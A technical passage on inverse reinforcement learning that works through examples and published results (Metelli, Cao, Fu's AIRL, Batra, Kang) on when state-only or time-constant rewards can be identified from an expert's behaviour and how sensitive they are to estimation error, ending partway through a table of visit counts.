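The April 2023 version of their paper has sign errors in this example. The main text gives the condition for the estimated set as r_2(s−) ≤ r_2(s+), but this is the condition for the true set and would make the distance zero. The appendix derives the condition for the estimated set correctly but then starts from the reward with −1 in s+ and 1 in s−. That reward is in the estimated set, not the true one, so the distance from it is also zero. Combining the main text's reward with the appendix's condition gives the distance of 1, so their conclusion holds.

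The table compares this with the distance when the reward may also depend on the action, which is 2ε/(4+ε).

| ε | True probability of s+ under a1 | Estimated probability | Distance, all rewards | Distance, state-only rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.049 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.0050 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.50025 | 0.49975 | 0.0005 | 1 |

Batra, for another purpose, adds a small bonus δ to the reward for the expert's action in every state, which lowers the advantage of every other action by exactly δ. A reward that depends on actions can always compensate for a small estimation error in this way (apart from some rescaling to stay within the bounds). A state-only reward has to change how the outcomes are rewarded instead, and since a1 and a2 lead to almost the same outcomes, the change must be very large.

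A similar problem arises if the estimate for a1 is exactly 1/2. The two actions then look identical, so every state-only reward fits the estimated environment. The estimated set contains all the true rewards, but it also contains the reward with −1 in s+ and 1 in s−. The nearest true reward is again zero, so the distance is also 1. Such ties are fairly common in small data sets. If the true probability is close to 1/2, 100 draws split evenly about 8% of the time.

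More data solves the problem if the two actions really differ. In this example, the estimated set is exactly right once the estimate is on the correct side of 1/2. When the transitions of a2 are known, reaching the correct side with about 97.5% probability takes around 1,500 samples of a1 for ε = 0.1 and around 150,000 for ε = 0.01. The counterexample rules out a guarantee that depends only on the size of the estimation error, like the one for unrestricted rewards. The error also has to be small relative to the difference between the actions, which isn't known in advance.

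If the two actions are identical, more data doesn't help. Every state-only reward then fits the true environment, but any estimate other than exactly 1/2 excludes half of them. The chance of an exact tie falls from 8% with 100 draws to 0.8% with 10,000, so the estimated set is almost certain to be wrong in large samples. A learner could avoid this by treating differences within the sampling error as ties, but it would then sometimes ignore real differences.

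A distance between rewards arguably exaggerates the damage. Metelli and colleagues also define a distance based on behaviour, which is the value lost in the original environment by acting optimally for the wrong reward. By that measure, the two state-only sets are only ε/2 apart. Playing a2 because of the wrong reward means reaching s+ slightly less often, which lowers the value under the outcome reward by 0.05 when ε = 0.1.

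This answer works well for imitating the expert where it was observed, but poorly for predicting behaviour in a new setting, which is the use that makes the restriction attractive. If a2 improves to a 0.9 chance of s+, as before, a1 is still optimal under the reversed reward, and for ε = 0.1 choosing it loses 0.75 under the outcome reward.

### Experts who mix actions

When an exactly optimal expert mixes between two actions, the inequality becomes an equality, which can reveal much more about the reward. Suppose there are three absorbing outcomes, good, middling and bad, and the expert mixes between an action that always leads to the middling outcome and one that leads to the good and bad outcomes with probability 1/2 each. The middling outcome's reward must then equal the average of the other two rewards. If the expert always took the first action, we would know only that the middling outcome's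 reward is at least that average.

A single equality of this kind is fairly stable. If the estimated chance of the good outcome is 0.501 instead of 0.5, moving the middling reward at most 0.002 closer to the good one restores the tie.

Trouble starts when several equalities have to hold together. Let the expert face the same choice in two different starting states and mix in both. In the true environment the two equalities are identical, so rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three outcomes satisfy both. Now suppose the estimated chance of the good outcome is 0.501 in one starting state and 0.499 in the other. Subtracting one equality from the other leaves

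0.002 · (r(good) − r(bad)) = 0.

The good, middling and bad outcomes must all have the same reward, and the constant reward nearest to 1, 0 and −1 is at distance 1. A negligible error has ruled out every informative reward, and its size again makes no difference.

This is a general risk when the expert mixes between actions. If there are n states and the expert mixes between two actions in each, optimality gives n equalities in n unknown rewards. Constant rewards satisfy all of them, and other rewards do so only if some of the equalities are redundant. Independent estimation errors usually destroy that redundancy. The restricted set still contains the constant rewards, so a solver would return one of them without warning.

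The same effect appears in the two-outcome example. If a1 and a2 truly have the same transition probabilities and the expert mixes between them, every state-only reward fits. But if the estimated probabilities differ at all, only rewards with r_2(s+) = r_2(s−) fit.

In practice, an expert who mixes actions often does so because they make mistakes or have preferences the observer can't see. In those cases, treating each mixture as an exact tie infers too much from the behavior.

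### Inferring the environment from optimal actions

Optimal actions for state-only rewards also reveal little about the transition probabilities. Batra considers the inverse question of recovering the transitions when the optimal actions are known for every reward in a class, in a discounted, infinite-horizon setting. Two environments are indistinguishable if they have the same optimal actions for every reward in that class.

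For state-only rewards, he proves that two environments are indistinguishable exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of rewards in both. That set is the one Ng and Russell's condition describes, so checking this means comparing finitely many systems of linear inequalities. State–action rewards reveal at least as much, since they include the state-only ones, and an example with two states and two actions shows that they can reveal strictly more. The entries are the probabilities of moving to state 1:

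| Environment | From state 0, action a | From state 0, action b | From state 1, action a | From state 1, action b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In both environments and from both states, b is more likely than a to lead to state 1. If state 1 has the higher reward, b is therefore optimal everywhere. If state 0 has the higher reward, a is optimal everywhere, and if the rewards are equal, both actions are. Optimal actions therefore cannot distinguish X from Y under any state-only reward. Batra's argument depends only on which action is more likely to lead to state 1, so knowing the optimal actions for every state-only reward still leaves all four probabilities undetermined within wide limits.

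A state–action reward can penalize b directly. Let γ be 0.9, and let the reward be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, minus a penalty for playing b in state 0. In X, where b raises the chance of reaching state 1 by 0.4, playing b in state 0 is optimal for penalties up to about 0.49. In Y, where b raises it by only 0.1, the limit is about 0.10. A penalty of 0.2 therefore makes b optimal in state 0 in X but not in Y.

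Batra shows that, in general, the optimal actions for all state–action rewards determine every advantage, for every reward and every deterministic policy, even though nobody observes a numerical value. They still don't determine the transitions. With n states and m actions in each, the transitions have mn(n−1) degrees of freedom. If all transition probabilities are positive, n(n−1) of these remain undetermined, which is two out of four in the example. If rewards may also depend on the next state, the optimal actions for all such rewards determine the transitions completely, provided every state has at least two actions.

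The two-outcome example has the same structure as X and Y. Its state-only inequality depends only on which action is more likely to reach s+, so it stays the same if the probability under a1 rises from 0.51 to 0.99 but reverses if that probability falls to 0.49.

Batra's results require knowing the optimal actions for every reward in a class, which no ordinary data set provides, and they assume that these actions are observed exactly. He leaves open how much one could learn from a finite set of rewards, and how far the conclusions hold if one observes the optimal actions only approximately.

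## State-only rewards when the expert's choices are noisy

Some state-only reward always fits an exactly optimal expert, so optimal choices can never show that the state-only assumption is wrong. Noisy choices from an entropy-regularised expert can, because they constrain the reward with equations instead of inequalities, and these equations can contradict one another. If a state-only reward does fit, the noisy choices often determine it up to a constant.

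### When a state-only reward exists

Recall that, in the infinite-horizon setting, every reward compatible with the expert has the form

f(s,a) = λ · log π(a|s) − γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · v(s') + v(s),

where v can be any function of the state. For f to be state-only, it must take the same value for every action in a given state. The last term already does, so v has to make the first two terms balance. If the expert plays one action more often than another, the expected next value after that action must be higher by exactly the right amount.

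To write this for all states at once, pick a reference action a0. Let Δlog π(a) be the list of differences log π(a|s) − log π(a0|s), one for each state. Let T(a) be the table of transition probabilities under action a, and let ΔT(a) = T(a) − T(a0). Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues states that a state-only reward exists if and only if some v satisfies

λ · Δlog π(a) = γ · ΔT(a) v for every action a.

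With n states and k actions, the same v must satisfy all n(k−1) equations. Adding a constant to v changes neither side of any equation, so v has only n−1 free unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 30 equations in 9 unknowns, so a policy must meet at least 21 separate conditions before any state-only reward can produce it.

A case with two states shows what these conditions look like. From either state, action a leads to state 1 and action b leads to state 2. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and suppose the expert plays b with probability 0.6 in both states. With a as the reference action, the equation is the same in each state:

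log(0.6/0.4) = 0.9 · (v(2) − v(1)).

The logarithm is about 0.405, so v(2) − v(1) is about 0.45. Putting this into the formula for f gives f(2) − f(1) ≈ 0.45, so the expert prefers state 2 by that amount.

Now suppose the expert plays b with probability 0.60 in state 1 and 0.61 in state 2. Matching the first probability still requires v(2) − v(1) ≈ 0.45, but matching the second requires about 0.50, so no state-only reward fits. Each action leads to the same place from both states, so under a state-only reward the expert faces the same choice in both and must make it with the same probabilities. A reward that may depend on the action can fit the expert's choices by adding about 0.04 for playing b in state 2.

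A gap of one percentage point could easily come from sampling. If we estimate each probability from 1,000 visits, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, and a gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors only after around 19,000 visits to each state. Even if the true probabilities are equal, two observed frequencies will rarely match exactly, so the restricted feasible set computed from estimates will usually be empty whether or not the assumption is true. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution for such cases. Telling a false assumption from noise requires a statistical test.

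Some comparisons that gave no information when the expert was exactly optimal become informative when the expert's choices are noisy. If whistling on the way to the kitchen doesn't affect where the expert ends up, the corresponding row of ΔT(a) is zero, and the equation requires the expert to whistle exactly half the time. An expert who whistles on 90% of trips therefore cannot have a state-only reward. Similarly, in a finite-horizon problem without a terminal reward, an expert with a state-only reward must play all actions equally often at the last stage. With 10 states and 4 actions, the 30 last-stage comparisons can be used to test whether any state-only reward is right, although they still don't help identify which one.

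### When only one state-only reward fits

If the equations have a solution, any other solution differs from it by a function κ whose expected next value is the same under every action, so ΔT(a)κ = 0 for all a. Constant functions always have this property. Cao and colleagues state in Corollary 3 that the policy identifies the state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no other functions have it.

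One direction is immediate, since if v can vary only by a constant, so can the reward. For the other, suppose a non-constant κ has the property. Adding κ to v changes the reward by

κ(s) − γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a0) · κ(s').

This change is at least (1−γ) max κ in the state where κ is largest and at most (1−γ) min κ in the state where κ is smallest. The change therefore differs between these two states, so we have found a second reward that differs from the first by more than a constant.

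This is the same condition that determined which potential shapings of a state-only reward stay state-only. It depends only on the environment, so one can check it before observing any behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that one of its conditions for recovering a reward from two experts is equivalent to this one.

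In the two-outcome example, the condition fails only because the reward in the start state never affects a choice. The difference between the rewards in s+ and s− is still fixed.

When transitions are deterministic, one can check the condition by looking at which moves are possible. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either of them from the same state. Links also chain, so if the first state is linked to the second and the second to the third, the first is linked to the third. An environment is reward-decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Corollary 4 of Cao and colleagues states that, with deterministic transitions, the policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is reward-decomposable (again assuming that such a reward exists).

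This is because κ must have the same expected next value under every action. With deterministic transitions, κ must therefore be equal at any two states the agent can reach in one step from the same state. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, κ is constant.

The three-state example that Cao and colleagues use in their discussion of finite horizons fails this test. From state A the agent can move to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. B and C are linked because the agent can reach both from A. But the agent can enter A only from B, and it can't go anywhere else from B, so A isn't linked to either of the other states.

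Adding c to the reward in A and −γc to the reward in B leaves behaviour the same, although the change is state-only and not constant. An agent that passes through B loses γc there and gains c one step later in A, which is worth γc at B after discounting, so the two cancel. If the agent starts in A, it gains an extra c at the beginning, whatever it does next. If it starts in C, it moves to B and the same cancellation follows.

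For example, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and c = 1, the expert moves from A to B about 56% of the time whether the rewards in A, B and C are all 0 or are 1, −0.9 and 0. It slightly prefers B to C because B leads back sooner to A, the only state with a choice and therefore with an entropy bonus. If the expert gains the option of staying in A, it stays about 53% of the time under the first reward and about 82% under the second, because under the second it can collect 1 at every step by staying. If it had had this option from the beginning, A would have been linked to B and C, and the two rewards could have been told apart from its choices. The ambiguity also disappears over a suitable finite horizon if the reward must stay the same at every stage.

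This kind of failure is fairly common. On a chessboard where every move leads to a neighbouring square of the other colour, each square is linked only to squares of its own colour. Adding c to the reward on every white square and −γc on every black one then leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Allowing the agent to stay where it is fixes the problem here too.

With random transitions, links are not enough. In the earlier example, one action always leads to a middling outcome and the other leads to a good or a bad outcome with probability 1/2 each. All three outcomes are linked, but a function κ with the values 1, 0 and −1 for good, middling and bad has an expected next value of 0 under both actions, so the choice doesn't rule it out. For random transitions, Corollary 4 therefore also requires that, in every state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities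 equal the number of possible next states. The example fails this condition because it has two actions and three possible next states. Adding a third action that always led to the good outcome would meet it.

This condition doesn't have to hold in every state. Corollary 3 requires only n−1 independent equations in total, and these can come from comparisons in different states.

### One reward, found in the wrong place

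A unique reward can still be very sensitive to errors in the transitions. Take the two-stage version of the two-outcome example with the outcome reward, where a1 leads to s+ with probability 1/2 + ε/4 and a2 with probability 1/2. The expert's choice probabilities reveal that the Q-value of a1 is ε/2 higher. For a state-only reward this means

(ε/4) · (r_2(s+) − r_2(s−)) = ε/2,

so the two outcomes must differ by 2. Within the bounds of −1 and 1, only a reward of 1 in s+ and −1 in s− achieves this.

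If the estimated probability for a1 is 1/2 − ε/4, the difference has to be −2, and the only reward that fits is −1 in s+ and 1 in s−. The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated restricted sets is then 2, the largest possible, however small ε is. For the exactly optimal expert, the distance was 1. If the estimate is 1/2 + ε/8, on the correct side of 1/2, the difference would have to be 4, and no bounded state-only reward fits.

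Observing the exact strength of the expert's preference has made the answer more precise, but also dependent on the exact size of a small difference between two actions.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Solving Cao and colleagues' equations requires a table of transition probabilities, which is impractical for, say, a simulated robot with continuous movements. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposed adversarial IRL (AIRL), which needs only sampled transitions. AIRL alternates between training a learner to imitate the expert and training a classifier (the "discriminator") to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's.

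For a move from s to s' by action a, the classifier estimates the probability that it came from the expert as

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / ( exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s) ),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned score of the form

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γ · h(s') − h(s).

The function g is meant to become the reward, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. D includes the learner's policy because a high score should count as evidence that the expert chose the action only if the learner wouldn't often choose it too. The learner receives log D − log(1 − D) as its reward. This equals f − log π(a|s), so the learner maximises the score plus an entropy bonus with λ = 1.

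If training succeeds completely, the learner acts exactly like the expert. Even the best classifier then can't tell the two apart, so D is 1/2 everywhere and f(s,a,s') must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability of playing a. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, stresses that the method has then recovered only the expert's choice probabilities, which we could also estimate by counting. With λ = 1, their logarithm equals Q(s,a) − V(s), the relative value of the action, which doesn't tell us how much of that value comes from the immediate reward.

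The form of f has to do the rest. If the expert's true reward r is state-only and the transitions are deterministic, then

Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γ · V(s') − V(s).

This has the same form as f, with r in place of g and V in place of h. If all states are linked, this way of splitting the score is unique up to a constant, so h = V + c and g = r + (1−γ)c for some number c.

In the two-state case, where the expert plays b with probability 0.6, the score must be log 0.4 ≈ −0.92 for every move to state 1 and log 0.6 ≈ −0.51 for every move to state 2. The difference of about 0.41 can only come from γh(s'), so h(2) − h(1) is about 0.45. Moves to state 1 have the same score from both states, so g(2) − g(1) equals h(2) − h(1). This gives the same reward difference, about 0.45, that we calculated from Theorem 5.

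Fu and colleagues also give a more general argument for state-only rewards. They call a learned reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of transition probabilities if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Suppose the true reward is state-only. They prove that if the environment satisfies a "decomposability" condition, any state-only reward that explains the expert there is disentangled for all environments (Theorem 5.1). Conversely, only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all environments (Theorem 5.2). Their proof of the converse takes a reward for visiting one destination and a penalty for visiting another, and assigns each to the action that leads there instead. If the two actions then swap destinations, an agent that optimizes the reassigned reward goes to the penalized one.

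*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that, for state–action rewards, generalising to new environments requires recovering the reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping. None of this shows that experts have state-only rewards. If the true reward depends on actions, then it is that reward that predicts correctly in every environment.

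### The role of the actions

Cao and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues don't state precisely what role actions play in the decomposability condition, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. Fu and colleagues define two states as linked if some state can reach both with positive probability in one step, without mentioning actions. Cao and colleagues' counterexample is an environment with a single action that can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but an expert with one action never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward.

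The problem comes from one step in the proof of Theorem 5.1. Fu and colleagues correctly derive that the expected next value of a certain function must be the same for every action, and then conclude that the function itself must be the same at every possible next state. That inference is valid for deterministic transitions but not for random ones, as the choice between the middling outcome and the gamble shows.

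Theorem C.1, which is about AIRL itself, does assume deterministic transitions, so the objection does not affect it. The theorem also requires the classifier to reach the exact optimum.

Kang describes another difficulty that random transitions cause for AIRL. The score f depends on the state the agent reaches, but the expert's probability of playing an action does not. In the two-outcome example, both s+ and s− can follow a1. For f to equal log π(a1|s0) in both cases, h must be the same in s+ and s−. But then a2 receives the same score as a1, although the expert plays a1 more often. AIRL therefore can't reach its exact optimum here, even though a state-only reward explains the expert perfectly.

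Fu and colleagues describe f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the relative value. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. This removes the mismatch, apart from errors in the model, but uniqueness still requires the condition in Corollary 3, which Kang calls a completeness condition.

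### Testing transfer to changed environments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small, randomly generated environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the agent received a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when it learned a state-only reward, but only a shaped version when it learned a state–action reward. Corollary 4 doesn't apply if the random transitions can lead to more than four states, but the state-only result is still unsurprising, because comparing the actions gives 48 equations and identification needs only 15 independent ones.

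They then tried two simulated control tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The path passed to the left of a wall during training, but the wall was moved for the test so that the path passed to its right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and its two front legs were shrunk and disabled for the test. For each IRL method, they learned a reward in the training environment and then trained a new policy on that reward in the test environment.

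The comparisons were GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that scores whole trajectories, and GAIL, which imitates the expert without recovering a reward. For GAIL, they transferred the learned policy directly. They also trained a policy on the true reward to show what was achievable. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
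|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State–action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State–action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | None (policy transfer) | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Direct training | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL did almost as well as training on the true reward. The state–action versions had learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the state-only AIRL reward, the disabled ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. None of the other transferred rewards got the ant to move forward, but its score was still only about 41% of the score with the true reward. The state-only restriction did not help GAN-GCL, and Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from whole trajectories.

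These results are good evidence that shaping was an obstacle to transfer, since the two versions of AIRL differ only in what the reward may depend on. They are weaker evidence for the theory's details, because there were only two tasks, Fu and colleagues designed both to require transfer, and the goal in each is easy to express in terms of the agent's location.

The restriction also hurt performance when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, with 50 expert demonstrations, AIRL scored 1839.8 with a state–action reward, about as well as the expert's 1811.2, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. On the ordinary ant task, it scored 1238.6 with the state–action reward and 1089.3 with the state-only reward, and on two simpler tasks the gap was small. This may be because some of these tasks reward particular movements as well as the states they lead to.

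*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that its algorithm can estimate a state-only reward from the visited states alone, without data on the expert's actions. This practical advantage doesn't depend on the adversarial method.

### If the true reward depends on actions

Work from 2026 has mostly narrowed the claims for AIRL. Kang lists four requirements (a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, enough links between states, and an exactly optimal classifier and learner) and shows how the guarantee fails without each one. Rawat and Rust consider the first two "rarely satisfied in economic applications", where people's payoffs usually depend on what they do. For instance, a firm pays for a new bus engine when it chooses to replace the old one.

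The most visible possible failure is that no state-only reward fits. *Identification Boundary*, in the documentation of the estimation package econirl, reports a failure of this general kind. In a test with an action-dependent reward, AIRL failed all eight numerical checks, and the learned policy had a total variation distance of 0.40 from the correct one. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of actions.) The documentation suggests fitting a state-only reward first. If the distance stays above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the classifier's loss levels off above log 2, the loss from random guessing, the reward probably depends on actions.

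This test is useful, but passing it proves little. A state-only reward can sometimes match the data even when payoffs depend on actions, because rewards for future states can have the same effect as the missing action payoffs. The documentation's claim that such a match is impossible is therefore too strong. Suppose the expert in the two-outcome example truly has the action reward of 0.1 for a1, and λ is 0.1. The outcome reward produces exactly the same policy, so restricting the search to state-only rewards selects the outcome reward with no sign of a problem.

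The error appears only when the environment changes. If a2 now leads to s+ with probability 0.9, the outcome reward predicts that the expert will play a2 about 99.9% of the time, but the expert still plays a1 73% of the time.

Small action payoffs can also turn into large outcome preferences. The two actions differ by only 0.05 in their chance of reaching s+, so to explain the same choice with a state-only reward, the difference in reward between the outcomes must be 20 times the payoff. A payoff of 0.1 for a1 becomes a difference of 2, the most the bounds allow. A payoff of 0.2 would require a difference of 4, so no state-only reward within the bounds would fit.

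Letting AIRL learn a reward g(s,a) doesn't solve this. For any function h, one can choose

g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γ · h(s') + h(s),

with s' as the state to which a leads, and obtain the same score, as Kang points out. The classifier has no reason to prefer one choice of h over another. With h = 0, the "reward" is just the log-probability of each action.

Econometricians usually deal with action-dependent rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, often at zero. Kang shows that this determines everything else. With λ = 1, the value function has to satisfy

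V(s) = γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a_s) · V(s') − log π(a_s|s),

where a_s is the anchor action in state s. This equation has exactly one bounded solution, and the rewards of the other actions follow from it, even if transitions are random. The econirl documentation describes a 2026 method by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, AIRL-Het, that adds an anchor action and a fixed absorbing state to AIRL for the same purpose.

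Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which policies the model can represent, but it can still change the model's predictions. If we set the reward of a2 to zero in every state of the two-outcome example, s+ and s− must have the same value, because the expert plays both actions equally often in each. The preference for a1 must then come entirely from the action itself, which gives us the action reward. If the expert cares about the outcome instead, the anchored model will wrongly predict that the expert will keep choosing a1 after a2 has improved.

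## Rewards that do not change over time

The anchor action and the state-only assumption both limit how the reward can depend on the action. A time-homogeneous reward may depend on the action in any way but must be the same function r(s,a) at every stage. For an exactly optimal expert, this restriction can exclude every informative reward, and it is as unstable as the state-only restriction. It often determines the whole reward up to a constant when the expert is entropy-regularised, provided the observer knows when the process ends.

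### Constant rewards, transitions and policies

A constant reward is different from constant transitions or a constant policy. Constant transitions mean that each action has the same effects at every stage. This is a property of the environment, and the examples and theorems below assume constant transitions.

Under a constant policy, the expert behaves the same way at every stage. In a finite-horizon process, constant rewards and transitions usually don't produce a constant policy, because the expert has less time left at each stage. Someone who retires next month has little reason to start a two-year training course, even if they value the qualification as much as ever. A changing reward can also produce a constant policy. If there is only one state, and the reward for a1 exceeds the reward for a2 by 1 at stage 1 but only by 0.1 at stage 2, an exactly optimal expert plays a1 both times.

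If preferences do change over time, one could include the stage in the state. Every reward would then count as constant over time, so the restriction would exclude nothing.

### An exactly optimal expert who switches actions

Suppose there is one state and two actions, the same reward function r applies at both stages, and the expert plays a1 at stage 1 and a2 at stage 2. The action can't affect the next state, so only the immediate reward matters. The expert's choice is optimal at stage 1 only if r(a1) ≥ r(a2), and at stage 2 only if r(a2) ≥ r(a1). The reward must therefore be constant, which makes the expert indifferent between the actions and rules out a positive margin.

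The same happens over 20 stages if the expert plays a1 at 19 of them and a2 once. A single switch, perhaps a mistake, cancels all the evidence that the expert prefers a1. If the reward may vary over time, it can favour a2 at that one stage.

With more than one state, a reward that stays the same over time can explain why an expert switches actions. An action with a lower immediate reward may lead to a better state, which can make it worth taking early on but not at the last stage. Metelli and colleagues use this in their counterexample for time-homogeneous rewards. The counterexample has two stages and two states, s0 and s1. From s0, action a1 leads back to s0 with probability 1/2, and a2 with probability 1/2 + ε/4. Otherwise the agent moves to s1, where the choice of action makes no difference. In s0, the expert plays a2 at stage 1 and a1 at stage 2.

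At stage 2, the expert's choice of a1 requires

r(s0,a1) ≥ r(s0,a2).

At stage 1, a2 costs the expert the difference between these two rewards but raises the chance of being in s0 at stage 2, where the expert will earn r(s0,a1) instead of r(s1). It is optimal if

r(s0,a1) − r(s0,a2) ≤ (ε/4) · (r(s0,a1) − r(s1)).

Let r(s0,a1) be 1 and r(s1) be 1/2. The right-hand side is then ε/8, so the reward for a2 can be at most ε/8 less than the reward for a1. Both conditions hold if r(s0,a2) = 1 − ε/12.

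Now suppose the estimated probability that a2 leads back to s0 is 1/2 − ε/4. The stage 1 condition becomes

r(s0,a1) − r(s0,a2) ≤ (ε/4) · (r(s1) − r(s0,a1)).

The left side can't be negative because of the stage 2 condition, so every reward in the estimated set must satisfy r(s1) ≥ r(s0,a1). The original reward is 1/2 in s1 and 1 for a1 in s0. The smallest change that satisfies the inequality sets both to 3/4, which moves each by 1/4. The Hausdorff distance is therefore at least 1/4 for every ε above zero.

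The published example needs some repair. Its main text has the expert play a1 first and then a2, which contradicts the rewards, and it sets r(s0,a2) to 1 − ε/6, which is below the 1 − ε/8 that optimality allows. The proof in the appendix uses ε/12 and inequalities that match the labels here, although its last line sets the two rewards to 1/4 where it should say 3/4. For ε = 0.04, the Q-values in s0 at stage 1 are:

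| Environment | r(s0,a2) | Q-value of a2 | Q-value of a1 | Is the expert's a2 optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 − ε/12 | 1.7517 | 1.75 | Yes |
| True | 1 − ε/6 | 1.7483 | 1.75 | No |
| Estimated | 1 − ε/12 | 1.7417 | 1.75 | No |

The distance between the two sets is larger than the bound of 1/4. If both actions earn 1 in s0 and s1 earns −1, the expert is optimal in the true environment, but the nearest reward in the estimated set is at distance 1. The zero reward belongs to both sets, so the distance between the sets is exactly 1, as in the state-only example.

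If the reward could change between stages, lowering the stage 1 reward of a1 by ε/8 and raising that of a2 by ε/12 would make the expert optimal in the estimated environment. For ε = 0.04, neither reward would change by more than 0.005. A reward that is the same at every stage can't be adjusted this way, because making a2 more attractive at stage 1 also makes it more attractive at stage 2, where the expert plays a1. The rewards in s0 and s1 have to compensate for the error instead.

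As with state-only rewards, the jump disappears once the estimate is on the correct side of 1/2. The two sets then differ in proportion to the remaining error.

### Noisy choices and the time left

The behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert can rule out every constant reward. In the earlier one-state example, suppose the expert plays a1 with probability 0.60 at stage 1 and 0.61 at stage 2. Both actions lead to the same future, so with λ = 1 the reward difference r(a1) − r(a2) must equal the log-odds of a1 at each stage. The log-odds are log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.405 at stage 1 and log(0.61/0.39) ≈ 0.447 at stage 2. A constant reward has the same difference at both stages, so the restricted feasible set is empty.

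In larger problems a constant reward has to satisfy many more conditions. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 stages, the policy gives 600 equations, and a constant reward has 40 unknowns, one of which only shifts all rewards equally. The observed probabilities must therefore meet at least 561 separate conditions for a constant reward to fit. Probabilities estimated from a sample will almost never meet them exactly, so here too an empty set may reflect only sampling error.

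But if a constant reward does fit, the many equations are an advantage. At the last stage there is little or no future, so the expert's choices depend mostly on immediate rewards. One stage earlier, they also depend on the reward the expert can get at the last stage. If the reward is the same at both stages, any change in the expert's choices must come from this future reward. The observer can therefore separate immediate from future rewards, which a single policy in an infinite-horizon problem doesn't allow.

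In the two-outcome example, the outcome reward and the action reward both make the expert play a1 about 73% of the time at the start. If we could place the expert in the start state at the last stage, it would play a1 half the time under the outcome reward, because the process would end before the outcome could affect the reward. It would still play a1 about 73% of the time under the action reward.

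In the original example, however, the agent leaves the start state after one step and never returns, so both rewards are constant over time and both fit. Requiring a constant reward helps only if we can observe the same choice with different amounts of time left.

### Which environments identify a constant reward

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a condition on the environment. Suppose that after its last action the expert receives a known terminal reward g(s'), which depends on the state it reaches. (In the examples so far, g was zero.) Solving the softmax for the reward at the last stage gives

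r(s,a) = v(s) + λ · log π_H(a|s) − γ · Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) · g(s'),

where v(s) is the expert's value at stage H. Everything on the right is known except v. The last-stage choices therefore determine how the rewards of different actions in the same state compare, and leave one unknown number per state. Any two constant rewards that fit must differ by a bonus κ(s) that depends only on the state.

The choices at earlier stages have to determine this bonus. Call a rule that fixes an action for every state and stage a plan. A bonus leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged if every plan collects the same expected total bonus from the start state, and only then. For a given plan, this total is

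Σ_s O(s) · κ(s),

where O(s) is the expected number of visits to s over the H stages, with later visits discounted. A constant bonus always passes, because every plan visits the same number of states in total. The reward is identified up to a constant if no other bonus passes.

Cao and colleagues call the corresponding condition full action rank. It requires n plans whose lists of visit counts are linearly independent, where n is the number of states. They organise their proof slightly differently, writing the expert's value at the start as a known number plus the visit counts multiplied by v, which gives one equation for each plan. The left side is the same in every equation, so n independent lists of visit counts determine v up to a constant.

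The other condition, full access, requires that for every state, some choice of actions gives the agent a positive chance of being there at the last stage. Otherwise the observer would never see the last-stage choices in some states. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that if an environment has full access and full action rank at horizon H, the policy and the terminal reward determine the time-independent reward, if one exists, up to an additive constant. If the environment has full access but not full action rank, the reward remains ambiguous.

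According to their Theorem 3, the reward can be identified only if the environment has full access at the given horizon or a longer one. If the agent can't reach some state, its choices don't depend on the reward there. If it can never return to the start state, adding the same number to all rewards in that state doesn't change its behaviour, as in the two-outcome example.

Letting the agent wait in the start state would solve the problem in the two-outcome example. It could then reach three states from there, and the three actions would have linearly independent transition probabilities. With two stages, all three states would be possible at the last stage, and the expert's choices would identify the reward up to a constant. In particular, an expert who had waited would reveal whether it prefers a1 for its own sake.

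### Counting visits in the three-state example

In the three-state example, where A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, even a state-only reward was ambiguous over an infinite horizon. Cao and colleagues show that a constant reward is identified at horizon 7 if the agent starts in A. They do not discount, so we can simply count visits. Three of their paths are enough:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
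|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
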